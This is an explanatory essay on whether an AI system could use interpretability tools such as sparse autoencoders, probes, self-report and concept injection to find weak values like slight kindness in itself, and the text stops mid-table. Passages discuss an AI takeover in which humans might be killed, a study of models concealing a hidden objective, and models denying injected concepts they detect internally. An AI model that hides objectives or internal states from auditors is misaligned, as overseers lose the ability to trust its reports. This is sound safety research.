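# Can an AI find its own weak values with interpretability tools?

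## Background: weak values, features and the tools for finding them

In a self-audit, an AI system uses interpretability tools on its own activations, weights and behaviour to learn what it values. A neural network's weights are numbers that are set during training and fixed afterwards, and its activations are numbers it computes for each input. A value is a disposition to favour some outcomes over others when choosing. A model can have a concept without having a corresponding value. For example, a model that can tell a plea for help from a recipe represents need in some form, but need may not affect any of its choices.

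Suppose an AI system is about to revise itself, perhaps by further training or by designing its successor, and wants its values to survive the change. The easiest approach is to list its values and protect those. But the list may be incomplete even if the system answers sincerely. A value that has rarely affected a choice has left little trace in the system's past behavior, and possibly just as little in whatever internal state produces its answers about itself. If the revision protects only the listed values, an unlisted one survives only by luck. The question is whether interpretability tools could find values that the system doesn't report, and how small or how rarely active a value can be before the tools miss it too.

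A useful example of a weak value is weak kindness, a slight concern that weaker agents, here humans, get what they want. An AI with this value would make small sacrifices to help humans, but not large ones. Some researchers expect AI systems trained on human data to end up with a little of this kindness, while others think that very unlikely.

### Features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer of the network, every token has an activation vector, a list of numbers that is sometimes thousands of entries long. A single entry, or neuron, often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue, so an auditor learns very little from seeing it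 fire.

Interpretability researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations (sometimes a small subspace) that stands for one property of the input or of the model's state, such as "this text is in French". The direction can involve many neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a stricter definition, under which a feature must predict the presence of a concept and also causally affect how the model expresses it. The survey adds that straight directions are a useful approximation that holds in some settings but not others, because networks also represent some things in curved or otherwise nonlinear ways.

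A network uses superposition when it stores more features than its activation vector has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks that did this, and found that the feature directions formed regular shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. In the simplest case, a single number stores two features, for example with positive values standing for French text and negative values for a mention of a dog. A ReLU unit, which passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, recovers the French feature, and the same unit with its input's sign flipped recovers the dog feature. This fails only when a French text mentions a dog and the two contributions cancel. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in this case of two features in one number, the ReLU readout recovers nearly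 all the variation in each feature as both become rarer, while every purely linear readout leaves at least half of it unexplained.

The price of sharing space is interference. Write x for the activation vector, d_i for the direction of feature i (with length 1) and z_i for the strength of that feature on the present input. Reading along d_i then gives

d_i · x = z_i + Σ_{j≠i} (d_i · d_j) z_j

The first term is the quantity wanted. The sum is leakage from every other active feature whose direction is not at a right angle to d_i. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses this formula to explain which features end up with overlapping directions. If two features each fire independently on one token in a thousand, both are active on only one token in a million, so an overlap between their directions adds almost no error. If one feature is active all the time, the same overlap causes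 leakage on every input. Frequent and important features therefore tend to get directions nearly at right angles to the others, while crowding rare or unimportant features together adds the least error.

This is a problem for a self-audit because a value that is rarely active and contributes little to the training objective is the kind of feature that training could store in a direction that overlaps heavily with those of other features.

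It is still an open question how far the toy results apply to large models. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what to generalise from them. Barez and colleagues still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, for two reasons. Neurons can respond to several unrelated things even in networks with room for every feature, and the standard tools can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition.

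### Dictionaries, residue and probes

To find features that nobody has named in advance, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, also called a sparse dictionary. It is a model that rebuilds each activation from a few active entries of a large learned list of directions:

x ≈ Σ_j z_j d_j + b

Here d_j is the j-th direction in the list, z_j is how strongly that entry is active on this input, and b is a constant offset. Most of the z_j are zero for any one input. Each entry is called a latent rather than a feature because it may or may not match a feature the network uses.

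A small encoder network computes the z_j from x. Training adjusts the encoder and the list together, over a very large sample of activations, to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The squared term is the reconstruction error. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which rises with the total strength of the active entries, and λ sets how much reconstruction error a given saving in strength is worth. Designers usually hold the directions at length 1. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every z_j and stretching every d_j to compensate, with no gain in sparsity.

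Bricken and colleagues applied this recipe to a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer model. They trained on 8 billion activation samples, with lists of 512 to 131,072 entries, and examined one list of 4,096 in detail. They took no position on whether a network is in some deep sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

Without the sparsity penalty, the directions a dictionary finds would be close to arbitrary, because one can rotate a dense set of directions into another that reconstructs the activations equally well. Sparsity rules out most of those rotations, but Zhao points out that when two features always occur together in the data, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If a model's concern for users is active only alongside its polite tone, a dictionary may well contain a single entry for both.

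A made-up example with two dimensions and three features shows the machinery at work. Set b to zero, and let the directions be

- text in French: (1, 0)
- mention of a dog: (0, 1)
- concern for a weaker party: (0.6, 0.8)

If the French feature has strength 3 and the concern has strength 0.1 on a French passage, the activation is 3 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.06, 0.08).

Suppose a dictionary has all three correct directions and λ is 0.5. The true code, French 3 and concern 0.1, reconstructs the activation perfectly, so its loss is the penalty alone, 0.5 × 3.1 = 1.55. Another code drops the concern and sets French to 3.06. Its error is (0, 0.08), which squares to 0.0064, so its loss is 0.0064 + 0.5 × 3.06 = 1.5364, lower than the true code's. Setting French to 2.81, still without the concern, lowers the loss further, because the penalty also reduces the features that remain in the code,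 an effect known as shrinkage. Some later designs, such as the top-k autoencoder, don't use this kind of penalty. A top-k autoencoder keeps the k strongest entries and sets the rest to zero, which removes the shrinkage, but with k equal to 1 it would also drop the concern here.

The residue, x − x̂, is the part of the activation that the reconstruction fails to capture, also known as dark matter. In the version with French at 3.06, the residue is (0, 0.08). The dictionary has recovered 99.93 per cent of the activation, measured by squared length, but none of the concern. The residue alone does not reveal what is missing. Here it lies exactly along the dog direction, so someone who inspected it might conclude that the passage faintly mentions a dog. Shi and colleagues define the corresponding term in their notation as unmodelled structure or noise, so a large residue might hold features that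 the dictionary lacks, or it might hold nothing of interest. Practice is harder than this example, in which the dictionary already has a direction for the concern. A dictionary trained from scratch has to learn its directions, and one of limited size learns some features before others.

To build a probe, the auditor first names a property, then collects activations from inputs that have it and inputs that lack it, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. In the example, using the concern direction itself as the weights works badly. The reading is 0.6 × 3.06 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 1.9, of which 1.8 comes from the French. A French passage with no concern in it would still give 1.8.

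Training on labelled examples can produce a better probe, such as one that ignores the first number and multiplies the second by 1.25. This probe returns 0.1, the correct strength of the concern, and French text no longer affects it. But a passage that mentions a dog with strength 1 now adds 1.25 to the reading, more than twelve times what the concern adds. No linear probe in two dimensions can ignore both French and dogs and still respond to the concern, so whether the trained probe works depends on how often dogs come up in the passages the auditor cares about.

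Probes also cannot show that a model acts on the information they detect. Good accuracy shows only that the information is present in the activations, and Barez and colleagues note that a representation can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. A claim that a model values something therefore needs evidence from an intervention, in which an auditor adds a feature's direction to the activations (steering) or removes it (ablation) and checks whether the model's choices change. Shi and colleagues grade interpretability claims on this basis, with a successful probe near the bottom of their scale and a measured change in behaviour after an intervention near the top.

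### Why a slight value might matter

One reason to put this much effort into a term of size 0.1 comes from a dispute about whether a powerful AI that had escaped human control would keep humans alive. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, discussed the question online with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both worry about such an AI, and Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He objected only to the confident claim that an AI would care so little about humans, one way or the other, that it would use them for their atoms.

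Christiano defines kindness as caring about the preferences of whatever weak agents happen to exist, and he measures it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on helping them get what they want. He thinks humanity would collectively spend well over a millionth. An AI with astronomical resources could spend a far smaller share and still do enough. Soares accepts a version of this. He thinks that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents, in precisely the right way, there is a decent chance that the humans now alive would have an enjoyable future. That future might still begin with the AI storing people's brain states and running them later, which many people would count as dying. Christiano does not think anyone would have to die if the AI spent a billionth.

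As Christiano reads them, Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky put about 90 per cent probability on an AI's kindness falling below even a trillionth. He finds that hard to justify when humans, the only smart kind of mind anybody has observed, are more than a million times kinder than that. His positive case is largely that preferences, in humans and probably in trained networks, are a mess of many partly separate fragments, and that more fragments mean more chances that some of them are kind. To use invented numbers, if there were a thousand independent fragments, each with a one in a thousand chance of being kind, the probability that none is kind would be about 37 per cent. Christiano acknowledges that correlation between the fragments weakens this effect.

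The other idea is that evolution and training select only weakly against a preference for kindness that uses just a trillionth of a mind's resources. Whether a mind has such a preference then depends on accidents of how it forms, and nobody understands those well enough to be confident that the preference is absent. Christiano adds that language models learn by imitating humans, who are somewhat kind, and that training rewards the models for at least appearing kind.

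He does find one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were not very intelligent, but developers keep optimising an AI as it becomes more intelligent. Enough training on cases where kindness is a serious liability would eventually remove the AI's kindness.

Soares's main reply is that the word hides the difficulty. He calls the quantity "pseudokindness", thinks it is underdefined, and expects that most ways of completing the definition would not leave humans alive and well. An AI might satisfy the preferences of weak agents by granting their wishes, and only the most careful people would then make wishes that left them intact. It is also unclear whether such an AI would age a baby. To do right by people, an AI would have to decide between what they say they want, what their conduct reveals and what they would want on reflection, and Soares thinks humans would endorse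 only a small fraction of the possible versions. He even doubts that humans are pseudokind as defined. He might pay five dollars for all the fish in the world to get what they want, but not if the same five dollars could set them on a path towards learning the meaning of friendship. An agent can spend its whole budget, however small, on a similar goal that it likes better.

Christiano thinks this misdescribes how ordinary people help. Someone trying to help a creature will try something else if they see that it hates the proposed help. They don't need an elaborate theory of extrapolated preferences to notice that people object to being killed. Soares came to take somewhat more seriously the possibility that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans around and warp them in some direction it preferred, and he put the chance of this at one in a thousand or more. He remained much more sceptical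 that it would do right by them.

On the reading most favourable to Christiano, I think he has the stronger argument on the narrow point. A single observed case is weak evidence, but the arguments for near-certainty of zero seem weaker.

Soares's objection still holds, though, and it matters for an audit because finding a direction that tracks "kindness to humans" would not show which of the many versions of kindness the system has.

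Others in the debate doubted that a small amount of caring would last even if it existed. AIs that compete for resources and build successors may eliminate spending that gives them no advantage. A small kind preference can also lose to a larger, conflicting one. For example, people spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting animals, but far more on eating them. Self-audit is relevant to the worry about successors because a system could decide to pass on a slight kindness only if it knew it had one.

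### Four ways to be weak

In this dispute, a "weak" value is one that gets a small share of resources. A value that gets a trillionth of a budget need not make up a trillionth of an activation vector's length. Inside a network, a value can be weak in at least four ways, and interpretability tools handle them differently.

A value is rare if its feature has a low firing frequency, which is the share of tokens or inputs on which the feature is active. A rare value can still be strong when it is active, like the attachment of someone who ignores football for years and then thinks about little else during the World Cup. More data helps find rare values. A feature that fires on one token in ten million should appear about ten times in a sample of a hundred million tokens, though ten examples are not many to learn a direction from.

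A value is faint if it fires with small magnitude, so that it adds little to the activation vector even when active. For example, a commuter who passes the same beggar every morning may feel a slight twinge each time but be mostly occupied with catching a train. The concern in the numerical example was faint, with a magnitude of 0.1 compared with 3 for the French feature. Even if a faint feature is constantly active, the sparsity penalty can outweigh the benefit of representing it on every input.

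A value is lightly weighted if the network represents it clearly but it moves choices little. A shopper reads the animal-welfare label on a box of eggs, understands it perfectly, and would pay one cent more for the better eggs but not ten. In symbols, z_j is large while the effect of a change in z_j on the choice is small. To a first approximation a score y that decides between options shifts by

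Δy ≈ Σ_j (∂y/∂z_j) Δz_j

and for a lightly weighted value it is the derivative that is close to zero. Dictionaries and probes may find such a feature without trouble. They would not show how little it counts, or that it counts at all, and Zhao's caution about the formula applies too: it holds only for small changes, so an auditor should treat it as a source of guesses to test by intervention.

A value is conditional if it has an effect only in circumstances the system has not yet met. For example, a person without children might put their child's safety before their own if they had one, but a diary of their life so far would contain no instance of it. Similarly, a recording of every activation a network has ever computed would hold no trace of a conditional value, because the value exists only in the weights, which determine what the network would compute if those circumstances arose. Zhao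 makes the related point that an explanation of a model's behaviour can account well for the average case but miss an internal pathway that switches on only under unusual prompts. The kindness Christiano describes may be conditional, since it concerns how an AI would treat humans once it no longer needed them.

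## Starting with self-report: what a model can say about its values without tools

The easiest way for an AI system to look for a value is to ask itself. This takes a few hundred tokens and doesn't require a trained dictionary or probe. If the answer leaves out a value, the model may have no access to it, meaning that the process that writes the answer never receives the state that drives the choices. The model may instead have inaccurate access, so that its answer depends only loosely on that state. Or it may be unwilling to report a value that it could state correctly. The cause matters because honesty training cannot help a model report something it has no access to.

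A model may be unwilling to answer honestly even in a self-audit, where nobody gains from a lie. In practice, one run of the model answers a question from another run, and the answering run still has any habits of refusal and denial it learned in training.

### Asking for the weights behind a choice

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that comes closest to an audit of values. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to have made-up preferences, then asked the models what those preferences were.

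Each set of preferences belonged to one of 100 characters making one kind of choice. Macbeth chose between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For every character the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100, and the character took whichever option o had the higher score

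U(o) = Σ_i ω_i o_i

where o_i is the normalised value of attribute i and ω_i is its weight. The researchers then fine-tuned both models (trained them further) on 50 choices per character, 5,000 in all. The weights themselves never appeared in the training text.

To measure the weights the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices per character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best fit those choices. These learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. For the self-report, each model started from a fresh context without its earlier choices. It was asked to imagine making a decision and report how heavily it was weighting each attribute, but not what it decided. Averaged over ten such prompts per character, the stated weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

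Guessing does not explain this result. A model could guess ordinary preferences, since most people like high ceilings, but Macbeth's random weights were as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones. Plunkett and colleagues also gave the same prompts to the original models, without the fine-tuning, and those models' answers correlated with the learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

The design of Plunkett's experiment also rules out self-observation, in which a model reads its own output and infers what produced it, because the models had no choices in their context to learn from. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a language model that seemed to know its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Its answers actually tracked the style of the sentence it had just written, whatever the setting was.

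It is still unclear how the models do this. Fine-tuning on the choices may have also taught them to describe themselves correctly, without any introspection at the time of the report. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise it too in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, though they call the experiment the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. An audit could rely on a stored self-description as long as it was accurate, but later training could change a preference without changing the description.

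Training the models on accurate reports made their own reports much more accurate. Plunkett and colleagues showed the models the correct weights for 50 of the characters, tested them on the other 50, and then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the roughly 0.80 that is the best result they know of for humans describing their own choices. The training also improved reports about preferences that nobody had put into the models, such as which cereal they thought Jean Valjean would prefer. For these, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

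An AI's own values would be of this native kind, so the transfer is encouraging. But the control against guessing no longer applies. For example, a model's native view of Jean Valjean's taste in cereal is largely common sense, so the model could guess that view well from common sense alone.

### How small a weight a report can reveal

If reports and weights correlate at r, the best straight-line prediction of the weights from the reports captures a share r² of their variance. At r = 0.5 that is a quarter. The error that remains is

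√(1 − r²) = √0.75 ≈ 0.87 standard deviations

of the weights. Someone with no report at all, who guesses the average every time, would have an error of 1 standard deviation.

If the weights are rescaled to run from −1 to 1 and are spread evenly over that range, their standard deviation is 2/√12, or about 0.58, so the remaining error is 0.87 × 0.58 = 0.50. A buyer who puts a weight of 0.05 on natural light and 1 on floor area would give up a twentieth of the range of floor areas on offer to move from the darkest condo to the brightest. The error in her report is ten times this small weight, so we can't tell from the report whether she slightly likes light, is indifferent to it, or slightly dislikes it.

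Asking the model repeatedly would not make self-report reliable for weak values. A true weight of 0.05 shifts the expected report by only a twentieth of the report's standard deviation, so an auditor would need about 1,600 independent reports to detect the shift at two standard errors. The experiment already averaged each report over ten prompts, and averaging does not remove an error that all the prompts share. After training, at r = 0.75, the error is still 0.38. Reducing it to 0.05 would require a correlation of about 0.996.

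These figures may slightly understate the models' accuracy. Each set of five learned weights was estimated from 50 choices, so some of the mismatch may come from errors in those estimates. In other respects the experiment made the task easier. The prompt named the five attributes, whereas an AI looking for values it has not listed would first have to think of them. Every training choice also involved all five attributes, so none of these preferences was rare. And 0.05 is 50,000 times larger than the weight at issue in the dispute about kindness, if we read Christiano's millionth of an agent's resources as a weight.

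An AI may detect its lightly weighted values better by observing its own choices than by introspecting. Self-observation isn't allowed in a test of introspection, but it is legitimate in a self-audit. The AI could construct choices between options that differ in only one attribute, where even a weight of 0.05 would decide the outcome if the choices were not too noisy. But someone has to know which attribute to vary, and it may be impossible to stage the circumstances that would trigger a conditional value.

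Self-report would add most if a model had information about itself that its behaviour did not reveal. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for such self-knowledge mixed. It cites an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. Song and colleagues asked models to judge, for example, whether sentences were grammatical, and compared the judgements with the probabilities that models assign to those sentences. Each model's judgements, however, matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Even Binder's result may involve little introspection, because a model can predict a property of its answer by computing the answer and reading the property from it.

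### Acting on a preference without being able to report it

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated Plunkett's experiment on open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All of the models learned to choose well, and the weights behind their choices correlated with the intended weights at about 0.9. But in this comparison only the largest model began to report its new preferences. The reports from the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters correlated negatively with their choices, and the researchers offer only a speculative explanation.

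They then tuned the largest model's training and tracked the model over time. At checkpoint 1,000, its choices already matched the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only about 0.25. By checkpoint 3,000, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although no training example had included a report.

The fine-tuning was stored in adapters, small sets of extra weights at each layer, so Atkinson and colleagues could remove it layer by layer and see when the preferences disappeared. The later checkpoint responded to these removals five or six layers earlier than the first one did. The researchers suspect that a model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words can use a preference only if the network stores it in an early enough layer.

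An experiment on the 14-billion-parameter model supports this explanation. When the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, it could not report its preferences accurately. Its reports were markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, and training only later layers never made them as accurate. If the explanation is right, models that report poorly lack access to their preferences in a fairly literal sense, because the preference is in the weights and drives the choices but takes effect in layers that come too late for the process that answers questions to use it.

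If a model can report a preference only after sustained training, it may never be able to report a weak value that training has barely exercised. The delay is not universal, though. In a second model family, Gemma-4, reports either improved along with choices or stayed poor. The large Qwen3 model also avoided the pronounced early collapse in accuracy when it could reason before answering, though the researchers checked this in only one run. Reasoning may have let it try out some choices first.

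Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a way to check a report without reading it. They scored how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting, then compared the two sets of scores. The similarity averaged 0.34 across 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 across 32 that did not, but the two groups overlap, so a low similarity is not strong evidence against a report. Across 100 characters within a single model, similarity and accuracy correlated at only about 0.2, which is too weak for an auditor to use in deciding whether to believe one model about one value.

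### Noticing an injected concept

A preference weight is a lasting trait, but other research asks whether models can notice what is in their activations at a given moment. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by injecting concepts into the activations of Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations after a request to talk about dust and subtracted the average over other words. Lindsey then multiplied the vector by an injection strength and added it to the activations at one layer while the model answered a prompt. The prompt explained that a researcher might be injecting thoughts and asked whether the model detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word.

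Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked most often. At low strengths the model typically denied detecting anything, and at high strengths the concept dominated the answer or made it garbled. Random directions were harder to detect than concepts. The model detected none until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and at that length it detected them in 9 of 100 trials.

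These numbers are discouraging for a model trying to report a faint value. At strength 1, the vector is about as large as the change in activations when a prompt openly asks the model to talk about the word. At strength 2, the model missed about four in five concepts, even though the experiment had been explained to it in advance. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the concept.

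A concept can also influence an answer without the model reporting it. In one answer, with "ocean" injected, the model denied having any injected thought, then remarked that the ocean remained calm.

Singh and colleagues doubt that even the successes involve a model inspecting its own state. In Lindsey's design, "something was injected" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model could answer correctly by noticing only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and filled the prompt with instructions to obsess over a word. They could not test the Claude models, but Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, and both also reported injected thoughts on many of the new trials. When the researchers offered manipulation through the prompt as a third answer, the models still could not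 reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. According to Singh and colleagues' summary, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), by Lederman and Mahowald, argues that models notice that something is off but cannot reliably identify the concept, and often fall back on common words.

If detection is just a sense that something is unusual, it is of little use for finding values. A slight kindness that a model has had since training would be part of its normal state, so it wouldn't seem unusual.

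### Which part of an activation a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, offers a partial explanation of why models can report some of what they represent and not the rest. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds the directions in a layer's activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. Write h_ℓ,t for the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ for the activation at the last layer at the same or a later token t′. The lens for layer ℓ is the average

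J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

over token positions and 1,000 prompts. The derivative measures how a small change at layer ℓ carries through to the end of the network. Combining J_ℓ with the matrix that turns final activations into word scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The averaging is there to pick out a general readiness to say a word, as opposed to an effect that appears in one particular context.

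Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be built from a few of these directions, typically no more than 25. To see how much the J-space matters for reports, they took vectors for whole concepts, much like Lindsey's, and split each into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The part inside held a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance, or about a quarter of its length.

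They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, and they swapped the representation of the chosen sport for that of another. When they swapped the parts inside the J-space, the new sport entered the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. When they swapped the remainder at the same magnitude, this happened in 5 per cent. This smaller effect disappeared when they held the J-space fixed, so it had also acted through the J-space. They found a similar difference when they injected the two parts in a version of Lindsey's test.

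So the size of a representation is a poor guide to whether a model can report it. Most of what these vectors contained had almost no influence on the report, though it may well have other effects. In the background section's numerical example, the faint concern had a magnitude of 0.1, compared with 3 for French text. If it were split like a typical concept in this experiment, the part available for report would have a magnitude of about 0.025.

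The question also affects what a model can put into words. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage and predicted the next word in the correct tense, but the word "past" never appeared in the lens. "Past" did appear when the model was asked beforehand when the events took place. The model was using the tense in both cases. This suggests that an AI should ask itself pointed questions about particular values as well as open ones. However, a pointed question about kindness would probably bring "kindness" into the J-space whether or not the model had that value.

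Gurnee and colleagues found that a model with its J-space suppressed could still speak fluently and parse text but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. A value that enters into deliberation may therefore be easier to report than one that only biases automatic processing, though this extrapolates from concepts to values. The lens in its basic form also covers only single-token concepts, and because it averages over 1,000 ordinary prompts, it could easily miss a direction that affects speech only in rare circumstances.

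### When a model could report and doesn't

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can detect an injected concept internally while denying it in its answers. The researchers injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, then asked the model about them. By default the model denied the injection, but when the researchers read its intermediate layers as if they were about to produce output, they found clear signals of detection that faded in the final layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity to injection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false positives rose by only 0.6 per cent.

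The document also helped the model identify which of nine concepts had been inserted. The information that the model's answers carried about the concept rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would take about 3.2 bits, so the model was far from reliable, but it could detect more than just that something was wrong.

"Unwilling" may be the wrong word for such a model, since nothing shows that it was trying to hide anything. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were similarly reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that versions Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals did better. In such cases an auditor can improve the model's self-report by changing the prompt or the training, without giving the model any new access to itself.

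Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) studied deliberate concealment in *Spilling the Beans*. They wrote 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short dialogues in which the assistant gives one of the answers and then says truthfully whether it was correct. None of the 770 training examples involved a secret objective.

The researchers then gave the model tasks that each had an open objective and a hidden one, and told it to keep the hidden one confidential. In one task, the model had to book travel for a group of visitors while secretly using only American Airlines, even though its flights were far more expensive. These tasks ran for 20 to 150 turns, compared with two in training. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

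The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. The fine-tuned model almost always admitted it, and it made false confessions in at most 1 per cent of cases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives it admitted with the share of its confessions that were true, was 0.98, against 0 for the original. Follow-up questions recovered between 28 and 100 per cent of the details of the objective, depending on the task. When the researchers also supplied an innocent cover story, that share stayed the same in three of the four tasks. Questions about harm worked less well than direct questions about a hidden objective. After the training, the model could carry out the hidden objective just as well as before.

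Training the model to be honest about wrong answers to school questions thus also made it honest about secret instructions, which is broad generalization from a small training set. But the hidden objective was always stated plainly in the model's prompt, and the model confessed to what someone had told it to do, whether or not it had succeeded. The result therefore shows that training can overcome a model's unwillingness to disclose something it can easily access. It gives little reason to expect the same for a value that exists only in the weights, because even a perfectly candid model might be unable to state it.

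When a model's kindness is weak, a stock answer is also a bigger worry than false modesty. Developers train models to sound caring, so a model may well say that it cares about humans whether or not this affects its choices when caring means giving something up. Lindsey requires an introspective report to be grounded, meaning that it would change if the internal state it describes were different. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer fails this requirement if it is only repeating what it was trained to say, and a sincere-sounding claim of kindness could fail in the same way. To test the claim, someone would have to find the kindness in the network, change it, and ask the model again.

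## Searching without a hypothesis: which features a sparse dictionary learns first

An AI that cannot name all its values could use a sparse dictionary to look for the rest. But a dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and a large language model almost certainly has more features than that. Training assigns latents to the features that reduce the loss most, so whether a weak value gets one depends on how much representing it would reduce the loss.

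### One latent for each common feature

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a budgeting problem. Feature i is active on a share p_i of activations. If n_i latents represent it, the average loss on it when it is active is L_i(n_i). A dictionary with N latents then has the expected loss

Σ_i p_i L_i(n_i), where Σ_i n_i = N

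and the best dictionary divides its latents so as to make this sum as small as possible.

The loss splits up this way only under strong assumptions. Each latent must fire only when one particular feature is active, and its direction must lie in that feature's subspace. The subspaces of different features must also be orthogonal, which superposition rules out in practice. Michaud and colleagues know that real features violate these conditions but assume them for convenience.

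In the simplest case, every feature has strength 1 when active and needs one latent. Adding that latent reduces the loss when the feature is active from 1 to the sparsity penalty λ, because the reconstruction goes from missing the feature to matching it perfectly. If feature i is active with probability p_i, its first latent therefore reduces the expected loss by p_i(1 − λ), and a second latent gives no further reduction. Since 1 − λ is the same for every feature, the N latents go to the N most frequent features.

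Now number the features from the most to the least frequent, and suppose that the frequencies follow a power law, p_i ∝ i^−(1+α), with α above zero. The features without a latent add an avoidable loss of

(1 − λ) Σ_{i>N} p_i ∝ ∫_N^∞ i^−(1+α) di = N^−α / α

so the avoidable loss falls as N^−α. At α = 0.5, a dictionary a hundred times larger reduces it tenfold. Real dictionaries do improve along power laws, and Michaud and colleagues point to earlier work at Anthropic in which dictionaries picked up concepts roughly in order of their frequency in the data.

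The frequency order doesn't require features to be at right angles to each other. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume only that a fixed set of features exists, that few are active on any one input, and that their directions are distinct enough to tell apart. They prove that larger dictionaries recover a growing set of the most frequent features, provided the dictionary uses the right number of active latents. The guarantee is weak because it covers a feature only if its frequency exceeds, by some constant factor, the combined frequency of all features that rank beyond the dictionary's size. If the frequency of the i-th most frequent feature falls as i^−1.5, a dictionary a thousand times larger is guaranteed to recover only ten times as many features. In simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger share of the features than the theorem guarantees.

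Peng and colleagues also trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70 per cent of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger dictionary, and frequent features were more likely to have one. This fits the theory, although a self-audit would examine token-by-token activations rather than embeddings.

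Which features a sparse dictionary learns first depends on how often they are active in the dictionary's own training text. If a model's concern for people is active mainly in conversations with someone in trouble, it will be active less often in a dictionary's training text than in the model's actual use when that text comes from the general web.

### The threshold for faint features

Michaud and colleagues give every feature the same strength, so their model covers rare values but not faint ones. Extending it to other strengths takes a little algebra that is not in their paper. Suppose a feature has strength m whenever it is active, and a latent with a direction of length 1 represents it with strength z. The loss on this feature is

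(m − z)² + λz

which is smallest at z = m − λ/2, where it equals λm − λ²/4. Without the latent, the loss is m². The latent therefore saves, on average over all activations,

p(m − λ/2)² if m is greater than λ/2, and nothing otherwise.

At m = 1 this is slightly more than the p(1 − λ) above, because of shrinkage.

The latents now go to the N features with the largest savings. Rarity reduces a feature's saving but doesn't eliminate it, so a large enough dictionary will learn any rare feature that is strong when active. A feature fainter than λ/2 saves nothing, so no dictionary trained with that penalty will give it its own latent, however large the dictionary is or however often the feature fires.

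In the background section's example, λ was 0.5, so the threshold is 0.25. French text had strength 3, and the concern for a weaker party had strength 0.1. The table below adds invented frequencies and gives the saving from one latent, in millionths.

| Feature | Strength | Frequency | λ near 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 3 | 1 in 100 | 90,000 | 87,025 | 75,625 |
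| Rare, strong value | 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 87 | 76 |
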